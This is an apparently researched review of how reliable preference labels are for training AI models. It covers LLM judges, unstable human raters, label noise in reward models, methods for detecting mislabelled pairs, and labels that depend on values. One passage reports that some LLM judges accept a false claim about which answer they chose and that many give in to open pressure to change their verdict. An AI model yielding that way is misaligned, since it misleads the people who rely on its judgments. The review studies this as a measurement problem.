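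A more basic problem is that the labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work. A model that became better than the researchers at picking productive research could score lower on this benchmark. A developer who uses a judge to label similar data faces the same problem, because agreement with human raters shows whether the judge imitates them but cannot show whether its judgment is better than theirs.

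### Whether judges can replace most raters

One view is that judges are now good enough to replace most human raters. Results on MT-Bench and JudgeBench support this. On MT-Bench, the best judges agree with experts about as often as people agree with one another. On JudgeBench, the best judges are right on more than nine pairs in ten and rarely change their verdict when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. Few contractors could check hard mathematics and code that accurately at the speed and pay of annotation work. On this view, the poor results come mostly from small or old models, and the solution is to use better ones.

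The opposing view is that overall agreement hides failure on the hard cases. This explains why two judges can be nearly level on MT-Bench and 30 points apart on JudgeBench, and why some judges' flip rates triple on the harder set. The view also fits the results of *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tested judges on 3,808 tasks where an AI agent has to make several tool calls, some of which depend on the results of others. The judges' accuracy fell as the tasks got harder, and it fell 1.5 times as fast when they did not have the correct answer. On the hardest tasks without that answer, all six judges, from a model with 20 billion parameters to the strongest commercial ones, scored between 77% and 82%.

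Six judges are too few to support that paper's claim that its result is a structural ceiling that greater model capacity cannot overcome, especially since the ceiling moved with the prompt when weaker models had done the tasks. JudgeBench shows that better models can make a very large difference on hard questions, but a larger judge will not always help. In *AgentJudgeBench*, step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference, while a structured rubric added up to 6.5 points for some combinations of judge and agent. Supplying the correct answer lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.5 and 3.9 points. The paper suggests that they relied on it too rigidly.

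A judge can have high average accuracy and still do no better than chance on hard cases. If 80% of the pairs in a dataset are easy and a judge gets 97% of those right, it will be right on about 88% overall even if it guesses at random on the rest. None of the 21 judges agreed with experts that often on MT-Bench. The hard pairs may also matter most in training, since Wu found that wrong labels did far more damage on the closest calls than on clear cases.

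People on both sides agree about much of the evidence and disagree mainly over which pairs matter. The case for replacing human raters with LLM judges is strong where a good model could work out the answer itself, fairly strong for everyday requests where one answer is plainly better, and weak for specialist opinion. Pairs can be hard for models to judge even when they aren't close. In every TASTE pair, a confident researcher scored the two items at least two points apart out of five, and most models still did no better than chance.

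Anyone relying on a judge should ask how often it agrees with human labels on the difficult pairs alone, and on pairs of the same kind as those in the dataset. Those figures are reliable only if the human labels are. The researchers' first scores agreed 53% of the time, so Baig and colleagues could not have used them to tell a good judge from a bad one.

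## How reliable the human labels are

Two annotators label the pair about the grandmother's cold, and each picks a different answer. One may have clicked the wrong button, or may have no firm view and might choose differently tomorrow. They may understand "better" differently, with one looking for medical accuracy and the other for tact. Or they may read the question the same way and disagree about how much an 84-year-old's wishes should count, which is a difference in values rather than an error. The dataset looks the same in all four cases, but a developer should correct a mistaken click, give less weight to an unstable answer and rewrite a question that people read in different ways.

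| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Gold items, which have a known right answer | The annotator misses an item that careful people get right |
| An unstable answer | Repeated items | The same person gives a different label on another day |
| A different reading of the question | Reworded items and interviews | Labels shift with the wording, or annotators define "better" differently |
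| Real disagreement | Interviews, after the other checks | Each person's labels are stable and they read the question alike, but they weigh the reasons differently |

### Gold items and repeated items

*Play Favorites* (2025) describes a typical use of gold items. Three trained annotators scored each answer on several qualities. The researchers mixed in answers they had deliberately spoiled in some respect, removed anyone who repeatedly failed to notice, and had other annotators redo that person's work. A more expert team also scored 210 randomly chosen answers to check the ordinary labels. Spoiled answers catch careless annotators, but they are easy by design, so someone can pass them all and still be unreliable on close calls. The expert-scored answers include close calls, but a disagreement on one of those could be a mistake or an honest difference of opinion.

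Having people label the same items twice shows how stable their labels are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the first preference was only slight, the rate was 59% (17 of 29), which could be due to random choice. In the other comparisons, it was 74% (34 of 46). The researchers then used only the "much better" labels to test models.

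A simple model shows what 68% implies. Suppose each person has a usual preference on every pair and expresses it with probability p each time. Two labels match if both follow the usual preference or both depart from it, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8. One label in five would then be the opposite of what the same person would usually say. Two people with identical usual preferences would also agree only 68% of the time. A similar level of agreement between two annotators is therefore no proof that they disagree about anything.

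Changing the labeling format can change the labels about as much as changing the labeler. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students label 720 pairs from HH-RLHF. The students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and at another time they chose between the two answers or declared no preference. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice 60% of the time, while two different students' direct choices matched 59% of the time. Measured by kappa, students agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other (0.50 versus 0.40). Because the students used the two formats on different days, the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary instability in their labels.

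Of the items on which two students disagreed sharply in one format, only about a quarter also produced sharp disagreement in the other. Many developers assume that examples annotators disagree about are ambiguous, and discard them. When only two annotators label each item, many of the discarded examples would probably have caused no disagreement on another day or in another format.

### Reworded items and interviews

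Some annotators pass every gold item and label repeated items the same way every time, but answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeated items can't reveal this, because each person applies their own meaning consistently.

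A combination of checks can narrow down why annotators disagree. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were. In the second round, they gave the top score in 15 of 16 judgments of pairs that consisted of the same response twice. They were also highly consistent when the same pair returned much later in the opposite order. Yet they often disagreed with one another about similarity of meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many raters and graded scales, was 0.329 for meaning and 0.606 for form. Since the annotators were attentive and consistent, the most likely explanation is that they had different ideas of what makes two meanings similar.

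Rewording the instructions can change how annotators read the question, and therefore how much they agree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave ten freelance annotators paraphrased versions of the same instructions for 650 items. Human agreement had a kappa of 0.80, which changed by 0.07 with the rewording. The paper also cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

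These losses are modest, and they come from tasks on which people already agreed well. To learn more, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the criteria and reach their judgments. If annotators understand "helpful" in three different ways, the developer can replace that criterion with three separate questions.

### One greeting, three scores

Most preference datasets contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where one person happened to rate similar material more than once. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses. In the other, which *PluriHarms* (2026) introduced, 100 people in the United States score how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100.

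The researchers measured the similarity of two prompts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical prompts. In PRISM, they paired prompts that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9. In PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice, they accepted 0.7. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

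Both percentages include cases where a different score was reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the person scored a different response, although some of the differences may have been tiny. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers consider. It was 55% when they used a much larger pool of PRISM pairs with the same similarity threshold.

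The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. In four of the seven, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, such as a request for pupils' personal details compared with a question about how a school records grades. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which is consistent under the definition in the paper's appendix. Counting those cases as consistent would lower the figure to about 20%.

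The best evidence on reliability comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's question, presumably because they hadn't read it properly when they gave the 47.

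Ghafouri and colleagues read all 44 cases and judged that in 25 the person had no preference to report, as with the greeting. They attributed 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to mistakes, and one to a real but unsettled view. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk in the first group. They treat this as support for their categories, but they sorted the cases partly by type of content, so the pattern follows largely from their method.

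Three of the PluriHarms pairs ask for the same thing in different words, and on these 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The average scores for those two prompts were 80 and 65, so raters as a group found one wording worse and may have seen a difference that the researchers missed. A pair about reverse-engineering software is stronger evidence of instability. The two versions averaged 48 and 49, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, and the increases and decreases cancelled out.

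### Whether unstable raters change the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view, with 50 points as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Removing any half of the raters will change some verdicts, so a fairer test would compare the 17 with the number that flip after removing a random half.

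The measure of inconsistency is also questionable here. It divides the spread of a person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the spread expected from random sets of that person's scores, and doesn't use repeated prompts. Someone who gives a low score to a worried parent's question about self-harm and a high score to a request for methods therefore looks less consistent than someone who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm, although the first person may be the better rater.

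The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters make verdicts more lenient. The difference may partly come from how consistency was measured, because a person who finds everything on a theme very harmful will have a high average and little spread, and so will count as consistent.

One of several objections the paper considers is that training methods can already cope with unreliable labels by estimating how likely each one is to be wrong. For example, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapts DPO to allow for a different chance in each pair that the label was flipped. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise model can't distinguish a rater who has no preference from one whose preference depends on the wording, and that the two need different treatment. Their distinction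 is useful for redesigning a survey, but it is less clear that it helps someone who already has the data. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering by their measures produces a better reward model.

Random errors average out in a large dataset, but if unstable raters really are more lenient, collecting more labels from them will only make the lenient verdict look more certain. This concern is only as strong as the evidence that these raters are more lenient.

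Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't explain the results, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and subject. If they are right, clearer tasks and stricter screening may not be enough. Age, education, politics and other personal traits predicted almost none of the variation, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting a different type of person.

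The researchers accept the objection that nobody has established how common these problems are across preference datasets or how much they affect trained models. They also accept that human preferences may become less important as developers rely more on automatic graders and synthetic data, but they expect those preferences to remain central to safety training and evaluation.

In answer to complaints about cost, they suggest repeating only 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch random clicking but not to rank good annotators. If passing requires the same answer on at least 13 of 20 repeats, someone who clicks at random between two options would pass about 13% of the time, and someone who gives the same answer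 on 80% of repeats on average would fail about 3% of the time.

### Explaining a choice that someone else made

Interviews have a weakness too, because people can give reasons for choices they never made. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose the answer they preferred in each of 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, the next page showed one answer alone and asked why the participant had preferred it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that called it their selection. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

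One participant preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

Someone who trusts the page and can no longer see both answers may keep the original preference and still miss the swap, so it would be wrong to conclude that 91% of the preferences were empty. Wu used language models to sort the participants' explanations and checked the results by hand. In 42 cases (21%) the explanation clearly drew on the swapped answer. In 69 (34.5%) it fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine people who had reported no swaps described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

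The swap also came after the choice, so an ordinary annotation tool would already have stored the right label. The experiment is therefore better evidence about explanations than about labels. A fluent reason is weak evidence that an annotator made the choice being explained, or had that reason at the time. An interviewer would do better to show both answers, ask the annotator to choose again, and only then ask why.

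Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen LLM judges, most of them small or old by the standards of late 2026. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked for more detail. Nine judges almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

The judges could still see their earlier explanations, which made the mistake easy to spot. When Wu had them first reply with only a letter, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges almost never accepted the claim in either version.

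Open pressure worked far better than the trick. In another version, the message named the judge's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and the judge should reconsider. Half of the thirteen judges with usable results gave in at least 91% of the time. So when a judge reviews human labels, a prompt that reveals the existing label and asks the judge to confirm it may get agreement whether or not the label is right. It is safer to have the judge choose without seeing the label and let a program compare its choice with the label.

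### How wrong labels weaken a reward model

Wu tested two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Flipping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered the smaller kind's accuracy by 0.9 points, and flipping 30% at random lowered it by 4.5 points.

The margin, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, was much more sensitive to wrong labels. The average margin fell by half at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

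The Bradley–Terry formula explains how the margin can shrink so much while accuracy barely changes. Suppose 90% of raters would prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂. A well-fitted reward model would separate the two scores by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. If a fifth of the labels then flip at random, the share that favours y₁ is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and the gap becomes ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05. The model still ranks y₁ first, so its accuracy is the same, but it has lost more than half of the margin.

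A smaller margin may do little harm by itself, because a developer can rescale the scores. But flipping labels can also change many rankings with little effect on accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller reward models ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from models trained on the original labels, yet accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Nearly half of those changes must therefore have made the ranking match the test label.

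Wu then had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to select among them. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected answers. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Even the reward model trained on those labels gave its top answer a higher score when there were more candidates, as expected, since adding candidates never lowers the highest score. A developer who looked only at that score would have seen steady improvement.

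Flipping labels at random probably understates the damage from unstable annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed their minds most often when their first preference was slight, and Wu found wrong labels most harmful on the closest comparisons. Wu also notes that HH-RLHF already contained errors, so the true share of wrong labels was higher than the share Wu flipped.

### Using neighbours to find wrong labels

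If one wrong label looks much like a right one, a program can look for labels that don't fit with those of similar examples. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, applied this idea to HH-RLHF in four steps:

1. An embedding model finds the 15 prompts most similar to each prompt in the dataset.
2. A language model reads a pair, with the two answers in random order, and the program records the probability it gives to the human label. The program then repeats this 15 times, each time placing one of the similar examples and its label before the pair. The effect of each neighbour is log P(label | neighbour, pair) − log P(label | pair).
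3. The program averages the 15 effects, compares the result with the averages of the pair's neighbours, and flags the most extreme cases in both directions.
4. An LLM arbitrator receives each flagged pair together with the neighbour that most reduced the probability of its label, and decides whether either label is clearly wrong.

Suppose the neighbours of the grandmother pair are other questions about relatives and doctors, and their labels mostly favour the medically accurate answer. If the grandmother pair has the opposite label, seeing the neighbours will make the model rate that label as less likely, and the program may flag it. At the other extreme, the model finds a label very unlikely at first and somewhat more plausible after seeing the neighbours. The method measures how unusual a label is, so it can also flag a minority view that an annotator holds for good reasons.

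Song and colleagues flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set. Their arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 191 labels wrong. In one of these pairs, a user who had been drinking asked whether it was safe to drive. The "chosen" answer suggested trying to drive as a test, while the "rejected" one suggested taking a bus or an Uber.

The arbitrator judged the flagged pair itself to be mislabelled in 31.5% of cases (about 141), not 42%, because some of the 191 wrong labels belonged to neighbours. It judged 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs to be mislabelled, so a flagged pair was about 1.7 times as likely as a random one to be judged wrong. Flagging still missed most of the suspected errors. If 18.4% of all the test labels are wrong by Gemini's standard, there are about 1,570 wrong labels, and the 191 are only an eighth of them.

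The researchers also cleaned the training set this way, reversing 2,890 labels and deleting 974 pairs in which the arbitrator rejected both labels, and then retrained a model with DPO. Accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%. Deleting nearly all the flagged pairs, without an arbitrator, raised it to 68.79%. On the 142 test pairs whose labels the researchers had reversed, the best improvement was 3.5 points, or five pairs. A similar gap appeared when they continued training with five random seeds for each version, so the gain is probably real but small.

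### Who decides that a label is wrong

Song and colleagues gave the flagged test pairs to two more arbitrators, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Any two of the three models agreed on whether a pair had a wrong label for only 60% to 68% of the pairs. At least two of them confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38.

Gemini marked the label as wrong in 38.4% of the pairs, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. At those rates, two models would agree 53% to 57% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is at most about 0.3 between any two of the models.

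Claude and Gemini must have disagreed about which labels were wrong as well as how many. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to some arbitrators being stricter than others, but this can't explain most of it. If that were the only difference, Gemini would have reported every pair that Claude did and a few more, and the two would have agreed on about 87% of pairs. Random variation doesn't explain it either, since Gemini repeated its verdict on 90 of 99 training pairs.

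Agreement from other models is weak evidence that the suspected label errors are real. Three models that Song and colleagues tested disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the 191 suspected errors, compared with 35% to 39% of the whole test set. But they also disagreed with 53% to 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, and they may share Gemini's preferences.

People can help identify what kind of problem a doubtful label has. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) scored HH-RLHF with eight reward models, then had three people relabel 160 pairs and explain their choices. The three could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", options the original annotators did not have.

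In some pairs, all eight reward models ranked the "rejected" answer higher, and at least two of the three people also disagreed with the original label. The researchers judged 64% of these labels to be plain mistakes. In one pair that all eight models ranked this way, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The "chosen" answer recommends asking the dog, while the "rejected" one suggests a bed and toys.

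Where the three people disagreed, plain mistakes accounted for only 2% of cases. In 37% they saw the same faults but differed about how serious these were, in 29% they used different criteria, and in 28% the choice depended on the user's tastes. Where they agreed that both answers were bad, often because both were harmful, the original annotator had to choose arbitrarily, so reversing the label would not correct it.

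Estimates of how many HH-RLHF labels are wrong therefore vary widely:

| Arbitrator | What counts against the label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Eight reward models (Yeh and colleagues) | All eight prefer the rejected answer | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Song and colleagues) | It finds the label clearly wrong, in a random test sample | 18% |
| Eight reward models (Yeh and colleagues) | At least five prefer the rejected answer | 26% |
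| Researchers, as cited by Wu | They disagree with the annotator | about 37% |
| 50 people on Prolific (Wu) | They prefer the rejected answer | 44% |

The samples differ, but the error rate clearly depends a great deal on the choice of arbitrator and the standard of proof. The 44% includes close calls and unstable answers from the participants, so it is far too high as an estimate of annotators' mistakes. The 7% is a better starting point for finding slips, but it leaves out any that at least one reward model also made, and a few of the labels included in it may be right. An error rate for human labels means little unless readers know who the arbitrator was, what question the arbitrator answered, and whether "both are bad" was an option.

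## Labels that depend on values

A user who has hiked in the mountains for years, but only in summer, wants to spend a day there alone in January and asks for a packing list and a time to turn back. One answer gives both and warns in one line that a twisted ankle can kill someone alone in the cold. The other urges the user to take a companion or wait for spring, and gives no list. An annotator marks the answer with the list as "chosen".

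More facts could expose a fault in either answer, such as a head torch missing from the list. But suppose researchers followed 100,000 such users and found that the list led to three extra deaths and 20,000 good days out. Two people could accept both numbers and still prefer different answers, because one cares more about an adult's right to take a risk and the other about preventing the deaths. Further research could not settle which of them is right.

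A developer with thousands of such pairs faces three separate questions. The first is whether the label depends on values, and a machine can often flag when it does. The second is what a particular group of people would choose, which a machine can predict with an error that researchers can measure. The third is whose choice should count. Measurement can't settle that, so somebody with the authority to decide has to.

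### Flagging the pairs where values matter

One sign of a value-laden label is that people describe the two answers in the same way but prefer different ones. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, looked for this pattern in 50,013 pairs. They had 21 LLM judges pick a winner for each pair and also compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail, one at a time. They then estimated how much each attribute mattered to each judge:

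P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Here d is positive if the judge thinks A has more of an attribute and negative if B has more, w is the attribute's weight, and b is a constant. Suppose two judges agree that the hiking list is more specific (d = 1) and less cautious (d = −1), and b is zero. A judge who gives specificity a weight of 1.2 and caution a weight of 0.5 would prefer the list with probability σ(0.7), or 67%. If the other judge's weights were reversed, that probability would be 33%.

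Cao and colleagues examined 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the judges disagreed with the majority. On these pairs, two judges picked the same winner only 49.8% of the time but agreed on 84.3% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout answers, although all 19 found the same answer more specific. Seven people showed a similar gap, with 57.6% agreement on the winner and 92.8% on attributes. They judged only 21 hand-picked pairs, so this result shows that the pattern occurs in people but not how common it is.

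Some disputes are about facts, which the average over 87 attributes obscures. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more accurate. A program that flags every disputed pair will therefore include disputes about facts as well as conflicts of values. It would do better to flag pairs where the judges agree about accuracy but choose different winners.

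A pair may still need human judgment when models agree on it, because models can share a view that many people reject. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that human preferences vary much more than the answers of leading models do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. All 29 agreed closely where the grading rules specified what to reward. Where the rules did not, one examiner read them differently from the other two, and none of the models shared that examiner's reading. That examiner may have been an outlier among examiners too, but the paper treats both readings as coherent, and a developer who had asked only the models would have missed one of them.

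### UltraFeedback's trade-off

A dataset can favour one side of a value conflict even if nobody decided that it should. GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how the widely used binarized version labels the best-scored of four answers "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected". If a frank answer is paired with a guarded one, this procedure has to mark one of them as better.

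*Helpful or Safe?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested what the resulting labels reward. The researchers re-scored 500 random pairs and counted how often each scorer preferred the "chosen" answer:

| Scorer | What it rewards | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | General quality | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, overall score | General quality | 74.6% |
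| ArmoRM-8B, safety score | Safety, as learned from a separate dataset | 45.2% |

The last two rows come from the same model, so the drop between them probably reflects the change of criterion rather than a difference in the scorers' ability. So "chosen" does not mean "safer" in this dataset, at least by this scorer's standard. Developers who want a cautious model will need other data to teach it caution.

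All the scorers are trained models with their own learned preferences, and no person judged which answers were safe, so this result does not show that the labels are wrong or that the safety score is right. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that different language models do not share a definition of safety, so another safety scorer might have given a different figure.

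The size of the conflict is also uncertain. With 500 pairs, the 45.2% agreement rate has a margin of about 4 points either way, so the true rate could be just under 50%. Random label errors would pull agreement towards 50% but not below it, which suggests that the safety scorer and the labels do reflect different criteria. But many of UltraFeedback's prompts have little to do with safety. If the scorer matched the labels at the 50% chance rate on 80% of the pairs, it must have matched only 26% of the rest, which would be a sharp conflict over a fifth of the data. A slight bias against long answers across all the pairs could produce the same total. People could help distinguish these explanations by reading the pairs on which the two ArmoRM scores disagree.

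The labels also often differ from what people prefer. In the original *UltraFeedback* paper, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators on 59.7% of 400 comparisons and with the majority of three on 68.6%, where guessing among win, lose and tie would give 33%. Preference datasets can favor different qualities, too. Cao and colleagues found that longer answers tended to win in Nectar and to lose in PPE Best-of-K. A developer who merges such datasets mixes priorities that nobody has compared.

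### Predicting what a group would choose

Different groups of people rate answers differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. (These percentages probably describe odds, as is usual for the statistical model used in the study.) People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity in every group compared, so a developer who knows a person's group still can't predict that person's ratings well.

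*PluriHarms* supports the same conclusion. Raters' demographic and psychological traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in their harm scores, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27.3%.

A person's own earlier ratings are a better guide. PluriHarms gave GPT-5 a person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict their ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.5 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25.6 when it learned from everyone's average ratings and 38.6 for random guesses. Giving the model a person's ratings also worked better than giving it a written summary of their values. With GPT-4.1, the error was 19.6 points with the ratings and 23.3 with the summary.

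Models are much better at predicting a whole population's preferences than one person's. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people, with an emphasis on controversial and value-laden conversations. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of them back to chat with four models and rank them. GPT-4o then ranked the same four models on each person's behalf, using that person's profile and conversations. Across all participants, the relative model strengths implied by GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with those implied by the human rankings. This figure overstates the agreement, because it is based on only four models and GPT-4o put the top two in the wrong order.

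GPT-4o picked an individual's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, which is a reasonable ceiling for a model's accuracy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might come closer to that ceiling.

Many developers try the cheaper method of telling a judge to answer as a member of some group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* on 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the distribution of each model's ratings for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with that of real annotators. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and shifting every rating by one step on the five-point scale lowers it by 0.25.

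With no group in the prompt, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Telling a chat model to answer as a Black annotator made its offensiveness ratings less like Black annotators' ratings by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction. The chat models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype. Women's average offensiveness rating was almost the same as the overall average, but telling the chat models to answer as a woman still raised their ratings. The raw models, which had not been trained as assistants, did not show this pattern, and their ratings moved closer to every group's when the prompt included that group's profile.

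Testing a judge only against everyone's pooled labels can hide such failures. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether an LLM judge can stand in for human annotators, and applies it to DICES-350, a public set of safety ratings. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all annotators, but only one passed in every one of 13 demographic groups. The failures were narrow, and 13 tests give a judge more chances to fail than one does. Agreement within the groups was also about as low as in the whole pool. Still, a developer choosing between the two tests has to decide whether the judge should match the population as a whole or every group in it.

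### What a majority vote throws away

Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a coarse Reddit comment about politicians, which four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-level scale. The men all chose the second or third level. Two of the women found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle level and one found it very offensive. The men and women had the same average rating. The most common rating was the middle one, which only three of the eight people chose. A dataset that stores only that rating doesn't show that the women were split between extremes.

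Majority voting is a good remedy for mistakes. If each of three raters is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But suppose that 40% of people would prefer the cautious answer to the hiker, and that many pairs in the dataset pose the same conflict:

| Raters per pair | Pairs labelled in favour of caution | Gap between the two reward scores |
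|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.61 |
| 25 | 15% | 1.70 |

The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the labels. With more raters, the reward model learns a strong preference where the population has only a mild one, so a developer who pays for extra raters to remove errors also removes the minority's preferences from the labels.

Ali and colleagues tested several ways of handling disagreement. They trained seven models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways, and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became:

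| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only pairs on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

The paper reports that keeping every rating was 53% more effective than a majority vote, and takes this as evidence that disagreement carries information. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 ratings of 1,761 answers, while requiring full agreement left only about 260 answers. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both give at most one label per answer, and averaging still did about 45% better. This is still evidence against majority voting, but the 53% figure is weaker evidence than the paper suggests.

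Keeping individual ratings does not by itself help raters in the minority. A standard reward model gives each answer one score for all users, so a language model trained on a 60–40 split will still learn to favour what the 60% want. Models can also be trained to adapt to each person, but in PRISM-X this added little. Compared with the untuned model, a model trained on pooled preferences scored 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, and one that also adapted to each person scored 5.8 points higher. Pooling may be good enough for ordinary conversation. The individual ratings are most useful for finding contested pairs and deciding what to do about them.

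### A written rule as the standard

The best argument for machine checking here is that a developer can turn a question about values into a question about whether a response follows a written rule. Suppose a company adopts the rule "If a lawful activity mainly endangers the adult who asks, give the information and state the main danger once." The hiking list follows this rule and the plea to wait for spring does not. An LLM judge can check a million pairs against the rule without having the right values itself. The company has also made the choice in a form critics can read, instead of leaving it to whichever contractor saw the pair.

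This helps when a rule is clear, because judges and people then tend to agree, as they did on the bar exam. They agree less often when a rule needs interpretation or two rules conflict.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three leading models of the time check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. One user wanted a home-school curriculum that fit certain religious views, and the answer listed many science topics but left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 saw no false statement in the answer and passed it, while another evaluator judged that it broke the rule about factual accuracy. The text of the rule did not specify whether a deliberate omission counts as a breach. Better models may apply clear rules more accurately, but they cannot discover what the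 rules' writers would have wanted in a case they never considered.

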